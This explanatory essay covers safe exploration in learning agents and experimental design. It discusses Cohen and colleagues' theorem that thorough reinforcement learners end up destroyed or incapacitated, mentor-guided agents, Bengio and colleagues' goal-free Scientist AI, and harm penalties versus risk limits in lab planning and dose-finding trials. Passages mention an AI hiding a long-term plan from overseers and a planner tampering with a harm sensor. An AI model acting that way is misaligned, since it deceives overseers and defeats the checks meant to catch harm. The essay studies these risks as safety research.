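A penalty doesn't help. If each action has a 50% chance of disaster, a penalty of λ lowers both scores by λ/2, so they stay tied however large λ is. A constraint that caps the chance of disaster at α = 1% rules out both actions. A laboratory can usually do nothing instead, so its planner would be safe but learn nothing.

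According to Plaut and colleagues, researchers get around the puzzle by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, that it knows in advance what to avoid, or that it can ask for help. Penalties and constraints mostly rely on advance knowledge. Most learning theory assumes the agent can recover, which Plaut and colleagues consider unsuitable when the stakes are high, because a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

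### Why a thorough learner ends up destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues' theorem makes the sceptics' argument precise for one kind of agent, a reinforcement learner, which chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. The value V of the agent's policy is the weighted average of the rewards it can expect from now on, so V also lies between 0 and 1.

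Let V* be the value of the best possible policy from the agent's current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V* − V → 0 with probability 1

as time goes on. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over its lifetime goes to zero. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any precision. This includes worlds with traps and worlds whose rules change after a thousand steps.

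The standard is lenient because it compares the agent only with the best that any policy could achieve from the same position. An agent stuck in a trap meets the standard, since no policy could do better from there.

The theorem also depends on a "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. Without it, an agent that found a way to get nearly perfect reward forever could stop exploring.

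The main step in the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". According to this lemma, if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow every computable plan from that situation infinitely often, for any given number of steps.

Suppose the agent has opened a valve 50 times and will never open it again. One of the computable environments behaves like the real world until the 51st opening, then gives full reward forever. Because the agent never reaches that opening, it would have the same experiences in both worlds. In the imagined world, V* is 1 whenever the valve is within reach, but the agent's own value stays clearly below 1 because its real world has no heaven. That gap never closes, so the agent can't be asymptotically optimal unless it opens the valve a 51st time. The same argument then requires a 52nd.

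Suppose the agent keeps having recognisable opportunities to cause some event, and each would cause it with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent takes such an opportunity infinitely often. The chance that the event hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the chemist's drastic test has a 2% risk of destroying the reactor each time, the reactor has a 13% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.2% chance of surviving 300. By the theorem, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent stops having real opportunities to cause it.

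If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or left with no way to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent such as an autopilot would have to lose most of its abilities to become unable to cause a crash. The theorem also applies to any other event, such as poisoning a river. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, whose opportunities to cause the event may continue, but not at a steady rate.

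In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) had earlier designed an agent, Inq, that meets the stronger standard. Inq explores to gain information, and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring falls towards zero, but it never stops exploring for good. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 14 times in its first million steps and 21 times in its first billion, and the count grows without limit.

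### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem concerns an agent with an unlimited future and sets no timetable, so it does not describe a laboratory planner with a fixed list of experiments and a stopping date. If a learner explored with probability 1/t at step t and ran the drastic test every time it explored, the reactor would still have about a 65% chance of being intact after a billion steps. That chance would not fall to 10% until about 10⁵⁰ steps.

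The list of allowed experiments also matters. If a controller blocks every run above 16 bar, and the reactor can explode only above that pressure, an explosion is inaccessible from the start. The theorem still holds, but only because an engineer has removed the agent's ability to run experiments above that pressure.

The theorem also excludes agents that don't aim for asymptotic optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises the reward it expects under its own prior, may decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 25% probability to the uncertain action already giving 1 and a 50% probability to it never doing so. Each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before.

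Trying the uncertain action at the start has a value of about 0.59, which is more than 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never produce a reward. Another try then has a value of at most 0.46, so the agent takes the safe action from then on. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that try everything.

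Readers raised similar objections under Cohen's forum post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One wrote that he knows the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so he doesn't need to try everything. Cohen replied that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent still has to choose between giving up some knowledge and risking destruction. That claim is weaker than the theorem, because penalties and constraints are meant to manage this kind of trade-off.

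Another reader asked why the paper didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimal agents. Cohen answered that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any behaviour is Bayes-optimal under some prior. This part of the sceptics' case applies most directly to laboratories. A planner can make perfect use of its beliefs and still run a disastrous experiment if those beliefs omit the danger.

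### Handing exploration to a mentor

In the same post, Cohen sums up his view of safe exploration as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or some other trusted entity explore instead. The agent in the 2020 paper, Mentee, works this way. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward. To explore, it lets a mentor choose the action and learns from what happens.

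Mentee starts with two priors, one over possible environments and one over possible mentor policies. It calculates how much it would expect to learn about both if the mentor took over for m steps. The probability that it hands over control is

sum over m and k of [ 1 / (m²(m + 1)) ] · min{ 1, (η/m) · G(m, k) }

Here G(m, k) is the information Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor, and η is a constant that sets how readily it hands over to the mentor. Past expectations count because Mentee needs some chance of completing any long period of mentoring it starts. One-step periods have half the total weight. With η at 0.1, a one-step gain of 2 bits adds 10 percentage points to the probability of handing over, and a gain of 10 bits or more adds 50.

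An ordinary information-seeker runs an experiment when it expects to learn a lot from it. Mentee instead asks its mentor for help, and counts only what the mentor's own choices would reveal. Once Mentee has learned that the mentor never runs drastic tests, the information such a test would provide no longer affects how often it asks.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of asking falls to zero and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proof requires both priors to have finite entropy, and the hypotheses must include the real environment and the mentor's real policy, each with some prior weight. The guarantee doesn't cover safety as a whole, because Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what the mentor showed it.

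Their test used a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 about three-quarters of the time. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps, while the other three agents explored until they fell into traps.

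The penalty of −30 was part of the reward, but Inq ignores reward when it explores, so the penalty couldn't steer it away from the traps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a penalty fails when it applies to every step. It also gave Mentee, but not the other agents, a mentor who knew where every trap was.

Mentee lets the mentor act instead of asking for approval because a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions without being able to recognise the danger. A surgeon might avoid a fatal combination of steps only because it never occurs to them, and then fail to spot it in a machine's plan. Where the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, Cohen and colleagues prefer a simple veto.

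Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often a learner has to ask a mentor for help. They multiply the learner's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so a learner that is 99.9% safe per round has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class of policies that would be learnable if there were no risk of catastrophe, the learner can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as the mentor.

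The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also achieve high reward, in worlds that have infinitely many states and cannot be reset. The agent needs no prior over environments, but it needs a measure of similarity between states to apply what it learned in one state to others nearby. It asks for help when no state it has seen is close enough to the current one.

This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions, n, increases. The bound on the agent's total shortfall against the mentor after T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step therefore takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension, 256 times as many in three, and about four million times as many in ten.

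### Modelling the world without pursuing goals

A mentor makes exploration safer, but Mentee still pursues reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the goals. Its Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system answers each question with no memory of earlier ones, and its training never rewards it for what happens after it answers.

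The system can still help with experiments. It estimates each candidate's expected information gain (EIG) by simulating outcomes from its own theories. It then suggests experiments at random, favoring those with higher EIG, and people carry them out. To keep out dangerous or unethical suggestions, another copy of the system estimates each one's probability of harm and blocks any above a threshold.

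That last step is a safety constraint, and it is the main protection against drastic experiments. If the system suggested the chemist's two tests in proportion to their EIG, it would suggest the drastic one 89% of the time. Removing the system's goals protects against an AI that manipulates people for its own ends, but an honest system without goals can still suggest a dangerous experiment because the experiment is informative.

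The proposal relies on a prior that favours short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior weight, so 10 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this to disfavour theories that contain a hidden agenda, because the agenda would take extra bits to describe. But the prior also disfavours theories that include a complicated hazard, until the data reveal that hazard.

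Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of the system:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous, at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply the share by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. They argue that both quantities are small but don't measure them for a real system.

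The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors, such as an AI hiding a long-term plan from its overseers. It doesn't cover an explosion in the chemist's reactor, which could follow from a single honest mistake. The guarantee also defines safety relative to the posterior, not the real world. It requires the prior and the data to be neutral, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

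### Bounding harm by the worst plausible theory

When theories disagree about a danger, the usual approach is to average their predictions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for a more cautious approach. It imagines a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote might overrule that member, but the committee never underestimates the danger if it always adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate.

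Taking every conceivable theory into account would rule out everything, so the method keeps only the plausible ones. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction κ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any of the remaining theories as its estimate.

For example, suppose three theories make these predictions about one experiment:

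| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 1% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is about 1.4%, so a laboratory with an α of 2% would allow the experiment. With κ at 1%, the cautious method keeps all three theories, estimates the danger at 60% and blocks the experiment. With κ at 5%, it drops theory C, estimates the danger at 1% and allows it.

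Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is never below the true probability of harm, provided that

κ < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

This works even when each experiment depends on earlier results, as in an adaptive laboratory. The proof uses the fact that evidence is unlikely ever to count heavily against the true theory. The chance that the true theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

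The true theory therefore needs some prior weight, and the laboratory has to know roughly how much in order to choose κ. Under a prior that gives shorter theories more weight, a true theory that takes 20 bits to write down has a prior weight of about one in a million. For 95% confidence, κ would have to be below about one in 21 million. Almost any theory, however unlikely given the data, could then block an experiment.

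In their test, an agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten options with unknown average payoffs, and a payoff above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely theories, one of which was true, so the 95% guarantee would have required a κ below about 0.00005. With very small values of κ, the agent rejected almost every option and earned little, while with large values it often caused an explosion. With values in between, the method did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

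Even a version that knew the true probabilities often exploded when the permitted risk was 10% per turn. Taking that risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The cautious method may help more with faulty records. As long as a harm sensor works, "harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" fit the data equally well, so the method keeps both theories if κ is small enough. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harm under the first theory, the planner can avoid ever tampering with it. But Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to address it.

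### Replies from those who favour prices and constraints

Defenders of constraints reply that a learner can also infer a danger from safe experiments under similar conditions, instead of running the dangerous experiment or asking about it. The chemist did this when she raised her reactor's temperature step by step without reaching the limit.

Sceptics can answer that this worked only because she already knew her margin couldn't shrink by more than 0.5 bar per degree. But that limit is a single number, and knowing it requires much less than having a mentor who knows what to do in every unfamiliar situation. The guarantee for a learner that asks for help also assumes that similar states call for similar actions. So both sides rely on outside knowledge, but they disagree about how much is needed.

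Defenders of penalties can point to the Bayes-optimal agent that stopped exploring. It had no mentor or separate safety rule. It stopped because another try was no longer worth the reward it would give up. An information-seeking agent whose score includes a penalty for harm can stop for the same reason. This argument holds when the estimated probability of harm is roughly right, as it is for the chemist's 2% test, but fails when the planner's model leaves out the danger.

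Mentors have a similar weakness, because they can only pass on what they know. Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to a parent who lets a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. Parents can do this because they know which activities could break a neck. If nobody knows how much heat a new reaction releases, a chemist who takes over the experiment faces the same uncertainty as the planner, and she is also in more physical danger. Her best option is usually to start with a tiny amount behind a shield, so that she can recover if she is wrong.

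## Who decides how much harm a bit of information is worth

Even if the chemist knows her reactor well and the drastic test does have a 2% chance of destroying it, she still has to decide whether the information is worth that risk. Bayesian experimental design doesn't answer this question, because bits measure uncertainty and a destroyed reactor is a different kind of loss. Somebody has to decide how much harm a bit of information is worth.

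The approaches described so far differ first over who should decide how much harm a bit of information is worth. People who favour penalties openly state an exchange rate, λ, the number of bits they subtract for each expected harmful event. People who favour constraints refuse to trade information against harm and choose a permitted risk, α, instead. Engineers who build limits into the laboratory choose a pressure or a temperature, and sceptics leave the decision to a mentor. All of these choices give up some information to avoid some harm, so each implies an exchange rate even if nobody writes it down.

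### The break-even price of a reactor

A planner that uses a price of harm follows the subtraction rule, with harm in place of cost:

EIG(x) − λ · p(x)

The mild test carries no risk, so it scores 0.119 bits whatever the value of λ, the penalty in bits for destroying a reactor. The drastic test scores 0.919 − 0.02λ. The two scores are equal when 0.02λ is 0.8, so the break-even penalty is 40 bits per destroyed reactor. If the model's risk estimate were 0.2% instead of 2%, it would be 400 bits.

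| Price of harm (bits per reactor) | Mild test | Drastic test, 2% risk | Drastic test, 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.119 | 0.719 | 0.899 |
| 40 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.839 |
| 100 | 0.119 | −1.081 | 0.719 |
| 400 | 0.119 | −7.081 | 0.119 |

The penalty λ must exceed 40 bits to rule out the drastic test, even though the whole question is worth only 1 bit. A chemist who feels that a reactor is worth ten times the answer might set λ at 10, but the planner would still run the test. With a 2% risk, the expected penalty is only 0.2 bits, while the gain is 0.8 bits. The table also shows that underestimating the risk tenfold has the same effect as cutting the penalty tenfold. With λ at 100 bits, the planner rejects the drastic test if its risk estimate is 2% and runs it if the estimate is 0.2%.

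A constraint doesn't assign the reactor a single value in bits. With α at 1%, the chemist refuses the drastic test even for 1,000 bits, which implies that the reactor is worth roughly 50,000 bits or more. But if another test has a 0.5% chance of destroying the reactor and is only 0.001 bits more informative than the mild one, the constraint allows it and the planner chooses it, which implies that the reactor is worth less than 0.2 bits. People who think no amount of information justifies some harms can defend refusing the 1,000 bits, but it is harder to defend risking a reactor for a thousandth of a bit.

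### Penalties and limits as two forms of one rule

Despite this difference, a penalty and a limit are closely related. Suppose the limit applies to the total harm expected from a whole design, meaning a complete plan of experiments:

maximise EIG(design), subject to expected harm(design) ≤ h

The corresponding penalised problem is

maximise EIG(design) − λ · expected harm(design)

The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces a limit on expected harm with a penalty. Each value of λ matches a limit h equal to the expected harm of the design with the highest penalised score. No other design within that limit can be more informative, because it would then have a higher penalised score.

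The reverse, that every limit on harm matches some penalty, usually requires convexity. Roughly, this means that a blend of two designs gives at least the average of their information and at most the average of their harm. *cvxoptdes* obtains convexity by describing a design as continuously variable shares of the runs, such as 30% at one setting and 70% at another. It states that its penalised problem is the dual form of the same problem with a fixed budget. A laboratory can then choose either a penalty or a budget and get the same designs.

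Without convexity, some risk limits have no equivalent penalty. Suppose the chemist also has a medium test that is right 80% of the time, with an EIG of 0.278 bits and a 1% chance of destroying the reactor. If the limit is a 1% risk per test, she runs the medium test. But no penalty for destroying the reactor would make that test score highest. The drastic test scores highest when the penalty is below 40 bits, and the mild test does when it is above 40. At exactly 40, both score 0.119, while the medium test scores −0.122.

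She can fill this gap by mixing drastic and mild tests. Suppose she has ten separate questions and may lose at most 0.1 reactors in total, on average. Ten medium tests would give her 2.78 bits, while five drastic tests and five mild ones would give her 5.19 bits at the same total risk. Under a limit on the total, she would therefore choose the same two tests that a penalty of 40 would leave tied, and would have no reason to use the medium one. A limit on each test rules out this mix because each drastic test still carries a 2% risk.

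A limit can also have no matching price because tests come in whole numbers. With nine questions and a limit of 0.09 reactors, her best plan is four drastic tests, four mild ones and one medium one, and no single price selects that combination. This problem is common in medicine, where each dose must go to a whole number of patients. Filová, Somogyi and Harman (2025), in *Optimal Exact Designs of Multiresponse Experiments under Linear and Sparsity Constraints*, therefore search directly for whole-number designs.

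The problem also stops being convex when runs in the same batch share random variation, because the information they give is no longer a sum over runs. *cvxoptdes* handles this by solving a series of convex approximations. The EIG of a single experiment often isn't concave in its settings either. In Huan and Marzouk's algebraic example, it had two separate peaks.

### A price depends on its units

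The coefficient that converts harm into bits is meaningless without its units. Suppose a reactor costs £1,000 and the chemist sets the coefficient at 0.03 bits per pound, which makes the reactor worth 30 bits. The drastic test then scores higher. If a colleague converts the cost column to pence but leaves the coefficient at 0.03, the reactor becomes worth 3,000 bits and the mild test scores higher, even though nobody has changed their mind about the reactor's value.

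The units of information matter too. Many programs use natural logarithms and measure information in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. Someone who copied the number 40 into such a program without converting it would set the penalty at about 58 bits per reactor.

*cvxoptdes* notes this dependence on scale and offers an alternative that avoids it by multiplying the information from each run by a weight based on cost. Only relative costs then matter, as with the ratio rule. The package demonstrates both methods on 144 possible runs of a reaction used to make imidazoles, a family of ring-shaped molecules. One design weights each run by the inverse square of its cost, while the other subtracts the cost with a coefficient of 1. Both shift the 75 chosen runs towards cheaper reactions.

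Weights avoid the problem of units, but they still involve a judgement. Squaring the cost makes a reaction that costs twice as much count for a quarter as much per run, rather than half. The chemist has to choose whether to square it, because the software can't determine which is right. Only known constraints need no exchange rate between harm and information. The package's car-engine example, for instance, excludes combinations of spark timing and torque that might damage the engine or stop it running.

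### A ceiling on the harm of a whole campaign

The strongest technical argument for a price is that it can limit the expected harm of an entire campaign, however many experiments the campaign includes. Suppose the planner can always choose a null experiment, such as leaving the reactor off, which gives no information and does no harm. The null experiment scores zero. Since the planner always picks the highest score, every experiment it picks scores at least zero:

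EIG(x) ≥ λ · p(x)

Now add this up over the campaign. Since the total information can't exceed the prior entropy H on average,

λ · (expected number of harmful events) ≤ total EIG ≤ H

and therefore

expected number of harmful events ≤ H / λ

The chance of at least one harmful event can't be larger than the expected number, so H/λ limits that too.

If losing a reactor counts as 30 bits, the chemist can lose at most 1/30 of a reactor (about 0.033) on average while answering her 1-bit question. The planner runs the drastic test once, with an expected loss of 0.02 reactors. After that, an average of only 0.081 bits of uncertainty remains. A second drastic test would carry a penalty of 0.6 bits, which is more than the information it could be expected to provide, so the planner continues with mild tests or stops.

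The bound also makes λ easier to choose. Many people could say how many accidents they would accept, on average, for a complete answer to their question, though few have an opinion on how many bits a reactor is worth. If they would accept m accidents, setting λ to H/m guarantees that the expected number is no higher. For example, a laboratory with a 10-bit question that accepts a 1% chance of losing its reactor should set λ to 1,000 bits per lost reactor.

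The guarantee holds only if the null experiment is always available and harmless. If a manager requires a run every day and only drastic tests are available, the planner will keep running them long after it has learned the answer. The amount of harm accepted per bit of information also has to stay the same throughout. Finally, the score can't include any other reward, because a reward for high yield, for example, could outweigh the penalty for harm.

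The planner must also calculate EIG correctly. With a harm penalty of 4 bits, it subtracts 0.08 bits from the drastic test's EIG. If the software always overstated that EIG by 0.1 bits, the planner could keep running the test forever, because the error would exceed the amount subtracted. The bound on expected harm also depends on the model's probabilities, so if every true risk is ten times the model's estimate, the bound on true expected harm is ten times higher.

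The same bound holds when the experiments depend on each other or the planner isn't greedy. A planner that looks ahead may accept one experiment with a negative score to prepare for a better one. It can still choose to do nothing for the entire campaign, so the total score of its plan is at least zero, which implies the bound.

### When the information never runs out

The bound provides no limit if H is infinite. Suppose θ is a continuous quantity and each drastic experiment reveals one more binary digit of it, with a 2% chance of destroying the reactor. If the penalty for destroying a reactor is 40 bits, each experiment gains 1 bit and has an expected penalty of 0.8 bits, so the planner always chooses to run another. The chance that it has destroyed at least one reactor is 64% after 50 digits and 87% after 100.

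The laboratory can fix this by deciding how precise an answer it needs. Ten binary digits locate θ to about one part in a thousand. If the score counts only information about those ten digits, H is 10 bits and the bound is 0.25 reactors. The planner runs ten experiments, with an expected loss of 0.2 reactors, and an eleventh would add nothing to the score.

A supply of new questions has the same effect as a continuous θ. Suppose a self-driving laboratory works through a catalogue of 1,000 reactions, each posing a 1-bit question like the chemist's, so that the total H is 1,000 bits. At a price of 39 bits per reactor, just under the break-even point, the planner runs a drastic test for each reaction and destroys 20 reactors on average, within the bound of about 26. A price that seems strict for one question can therefore allow many losses over a long series of questions. To keep that bound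 fixed, the laboratory would have to raise the price in proportion to the size of the catalogue.

### How risk builds up under a limit per trial

A limit of α on each experiment has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It restricts the risk of any single trial, but the planner gets the same allowance again for the next one. SafeOpt's usual two-standard-deviation interval permits a risk of about 2.3% per trial. If 50 trials each carry that risk independently, the chance of at least one harmful event is

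1 − (1 − 0.023)⁵⁰ ≈ 69%

This matters more because an information-seeking planner tends to choose trials at the risk limit, as it did with the electrical sample, rather than far below it. It continues to do so when little is left to learn, because the constraint only caps risk at α, regardless of how much information a trial would provide.

The laboratory could divide a total risk of 5% among the 50 trials, as with the engine ramps, and allow 0.1% each. But it would need to know the number of trials in advance, and a campaign of 500 would need a limit of 0.01% each. The H/λ bound doesn't depend on the number of trials, because there is only a limited amount of information to gain.

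On the other hand, a price alone can allow a single very dangerous experiment. A planner with a price of 40 bits might accept a risk of almost 25% to run one experiment that could completely answer a 10-bit question. A laboratory can use both rules, with a price to limit total harm and a constraint to exclude any one experiment that is too risky.

An experiment's design can also limit the total expected harm directly. Filová and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with 75 patients, in which the expected number who have a toxic reaction or fail to benefit can be at most 10. This averages 13% per patient, but individual risks can differ. The trial could give 15 patients a dose with a 30% chance of a bad outcome if the other 60 had only a 9% chance. A limit of 13% on each patient would forbid this. Only the total matters when the harm is to a reactor, but with patients it is an ethical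 question whether 15 people should bear a greater risk so that others can benefit from the results.

### Information against patients' interests

Medical researchers have faced this choice for decades. In an early dose-finding trial, doctors give patients different doses of a new drug to learn how benefit and side effects change with the dose. They often learn the most from very low and very high doses, but a very low dose may not help the patient who gets it, and a very high one may poison them.

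*Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2011) names two conflicting aims in its title. Individual ethics means giving patients in the trial the best available treatment, and collective ethics means gaining knowledge that will help future patients. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, states that the goal of knowledge "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research subjects." Taken literally, this means that no amount of information can justify acting against a patient's interests. Yet statisticians have spent years designing trials that weigh the two aims, because a trial that produced no knowledge would expose its patients to risk for no purpose.

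A much-studied penalty goes back to Vladimir Dragalin and Valerii Fedorov in 2006. Cui, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?*, give a version of it. If E is the probability that a dose works and T is the probability that it is toxic, the penalty for giving it to a patient is

penalty = 1 / [ Eᵃ · (1 − T)ᵇ ]

The planner then searches for the design with the most information per unit of average penalty. The researchers choose a and b to reflect how much they mind a failed treatment and a toxic reaction. If both are zero, every dose has a penalty of 1 and only information affects the choice.

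For example, a strong dose might work 60% of the time and be toxic 40% of the time, while a weaker one works 50% of the time and is toxic 10% of the time. With a and b both at 1, as in the simulations by Cui and colleagues, the strong dose has a penalty of 2.78, which is 25% higher than the weaker dose's 2.22. If b is 2, the penalties are 4.63 and 2.47, and the gap grows to 88%. A doctor who feels strongly about toxicity can therefore make the strong dose much less attractive by raising b, but the formula gives her no basis for choosing between 1 and 2. The penalty grows without limit as toxicity becomes certain, unlike λ · p(x), which never exceeds λ.

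In *Adaptive Model-Based Approach for Designing Dose-Finding Studies*, Dragalin, Fedorov and Wu argue that such designs strike "a reasonable balance between individual and collective ethics". Whether the balance is reasonable depends on the penalty, and people can measure harm in different ways. For instance, in *Information-regret compromise in covariate-adaptive treatment allocation*, Metelkina and Pronzato (2017) count the patients who get the poorest treatment.

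### What the penalty does to the doses

In *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*, Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011) use a small example to show how a penalty shifts the doses. The response is a straight line over doses from −1 to 1, and the best dose is 0. The penalty for each patient is the squared distance between their dose and the best dose, plus a fixed cost, c, for including another patient in the trial.

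Suppose half the patients get a dose at distance d above the best one and half get a dose at distance d below. The information about the line, measured by the determinant used in D-optimality, is proportional to d². The average penalty is d² + c. Since the line has two unknown parameters, the design maximises

d² / (d² + c)²

which is greatest when d² = c. If each extra patient costs little, the doses stay close to the best one and the trial makes up for it with more patients. If each extra patient costs a lot, the trial needs to learn more from each one, so the doses move outwards.

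With c at 0.1, patients get doses about 0.32 from the best one, and the squared distances add up to 40 in a trial of 400 patients. A D-optimal design with no penalty would put everyone at −1 or 1, for a total of 400. A carefully tuned rule that gives each patient the dose that appears best would have a total of only about 6. The penalised design's total is therefore nine-tenths lower than the D-optimal design's, but its doses are still further from the best one than those under a rule that puts treatment first.

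Fedorov and colleagues also show that dividing by the penalty is equivalent to a constraint on the trial's total penalty. Both approaches put the same proportion of patients at each dose, provided the constrained trial gathers as much information as possible and can enroll any number of patients. Raising the limit on the total penalty makes the trial larger but doesn't change the mix of doses.

In *Penalized optimal designs for dose-finding*, Pronzato (2010) shows more generally that when a single coefficient sets the exchange rate between information and cost, a large enough coefficient concentrates the design around the lowest-cost doses, for suitable cost functions. *Penalized and response-adaptive optimal designs. Application to dose finding* reports the same effect in trials that update their estimates as results come in. It also proves that these estimates converge to the true values,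 provided the doses come from a finite list.

### Too high a price can also do harm

A cautious researcher might set a very high penalty for harm, because a low one can expose patients to harsh doses. As the penalty grows, the design approaches one that gives each patient whichever dose currently looks best. Fedorov and colleagues call this a best intention design and show that it can settle on the wrong dose.

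They simulated 10,000 trials for each of several models. In one model, the benefit rises to a peak at dose 0 and then falls. The trial begins with three patients at doses −1, 0 and 1, and each later patient gets the estimated best dose. The dose was stuck at one end of the range in 11.3% of the trials after 100 patients, and still in 10.9% after 400. Starting with twelve patients instead of three reduced these figures to 1.8% and 1.5%. Their penalised design never got stuck in this model.

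Extra patients help so little because researchers can learn the shape of a curve only by trying different doses. To locate the peak, they have to estimate the curvature, and a patient whose dose is at distance d from the peak adds about d⁴ to the information about the curvature. If the doses approached the peak at the usual statistical rate, the distance for patient n would shrink like 1/√n and the contributions would shrink like 1/n². Those contributions add up to only about 1.64, however many patients join. An early mistake can therefore last for the entire trial, even though the doses appear to have converged.

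One remedy is to vary the doses at random by an amount that shrinks more slowly, like n to the power −¼. The contributions then shrink like 1/n, so their total keeps growing. This exploration means knowingly giving some patients a dose other than the apparent best.

Fedorov and colleagues also report a much lower total penalty for their design in this model, 7.2 compared with 71.1 for 400 patients. But by the paper's definition, the fixed cost alone should be 40, so the reported totals must leave something out. The finding about stuck trials doesn't depend on those totals. It suggests that an extremely high penalty for harm within the trial can increase harm outside it, because every later patient may get the wrong dose.

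### Capping the dose

Other designs replace the penalty with a maximum dose. *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* describes an early version by Haines, Perevozskaya and Rosenberger, who looked for the most informative doses under a relaxed constraint against highly toxic ones. *LORDs* (Sverdlov, Ryeznik and Wong, 2025) extends the idea to trials that measure both benefit and toxicity. It allows no dose above the maximum tolerated dose, which it defines as the dose with a 20% chance of toxicity. A stricter version also excludes doses too weak to be worth giving.

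They compared these designs with a simple rule that keeps each patient near the dose that appears best. The rule raises the dose by one level after a patient shows neither benefit nor toxicity, lowers it after a toxic reaction, and leaves it unchanged after a success. The table uses their efficiency figures to show how many patients each design would need to estimate the whole dose-response curve with the same precision. It also shows successful treatments as a share of the number the best dose would achieve.

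| Drug | Capped: patients | Capped: successes | Capped, weak doses excluded: patients | Capped, weak doses excluded: successes | Near-best rule: patients | Near-best rule: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range of useful doses | 100 | 85% | 133 | 90% | 238 | 98% |
| Wide range of useful doses | 100 | 70% | 182 | 90% | about 5,000 | 100% |
| All studied doses safe | 100 | 79% | 169 | 94% | 588 | 100% |
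| Toxic at low doses | 100 | 96% | 100 | 96% | 102 | 96% |

For every drug except the one that is toxic at low doses, treating patients better slowed learning in the trial. Sverdlov and colleagues combine information and successes in an overall score, and the near-best rule ranks last on it for all four drugs. On successes alone, the rule would rank first or tie for first for every drug. The score gives equal weight to precision about the curve, precision about the best dose and success in treatment. By choosing those weights, its designers decided how much treatment success a gain in precision is worth.

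They also tried adding a stronger dose for the drug whose studied doses were all safe. The strongest original dose was 320 mg, with a 0.4% chance of toxicity, and the new one was about 1,000 mg, with a 22.6% chance. This is slightly above the 20% cap because, with a fixed list of doses, they treat the dose whose chance of toxicity is closest to 20% as the maximum. The new dose made the trial 5.4 times as efficient. Based on the reported shares of patients at each dose, a trial of 100 patients that included the new dose would have about 7 toxic reactions. The original design would need about 540 patients for the same precision and would have about one toxic reaction.

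Keeping the lower cap therefore takes about 70 extra patients for each toxic reaction it avoids. The larger trial would also undertreat around 135 people instead of 25, because a quarter of the patients in both designs get about 7.5 mg and the lowest useful dose is 80 mg. A limit on toxicity alone would not show this trade-off, so it is worth calculating how much harm the design implicitly accepts for the information it gains, even if the trial uses a constraint.

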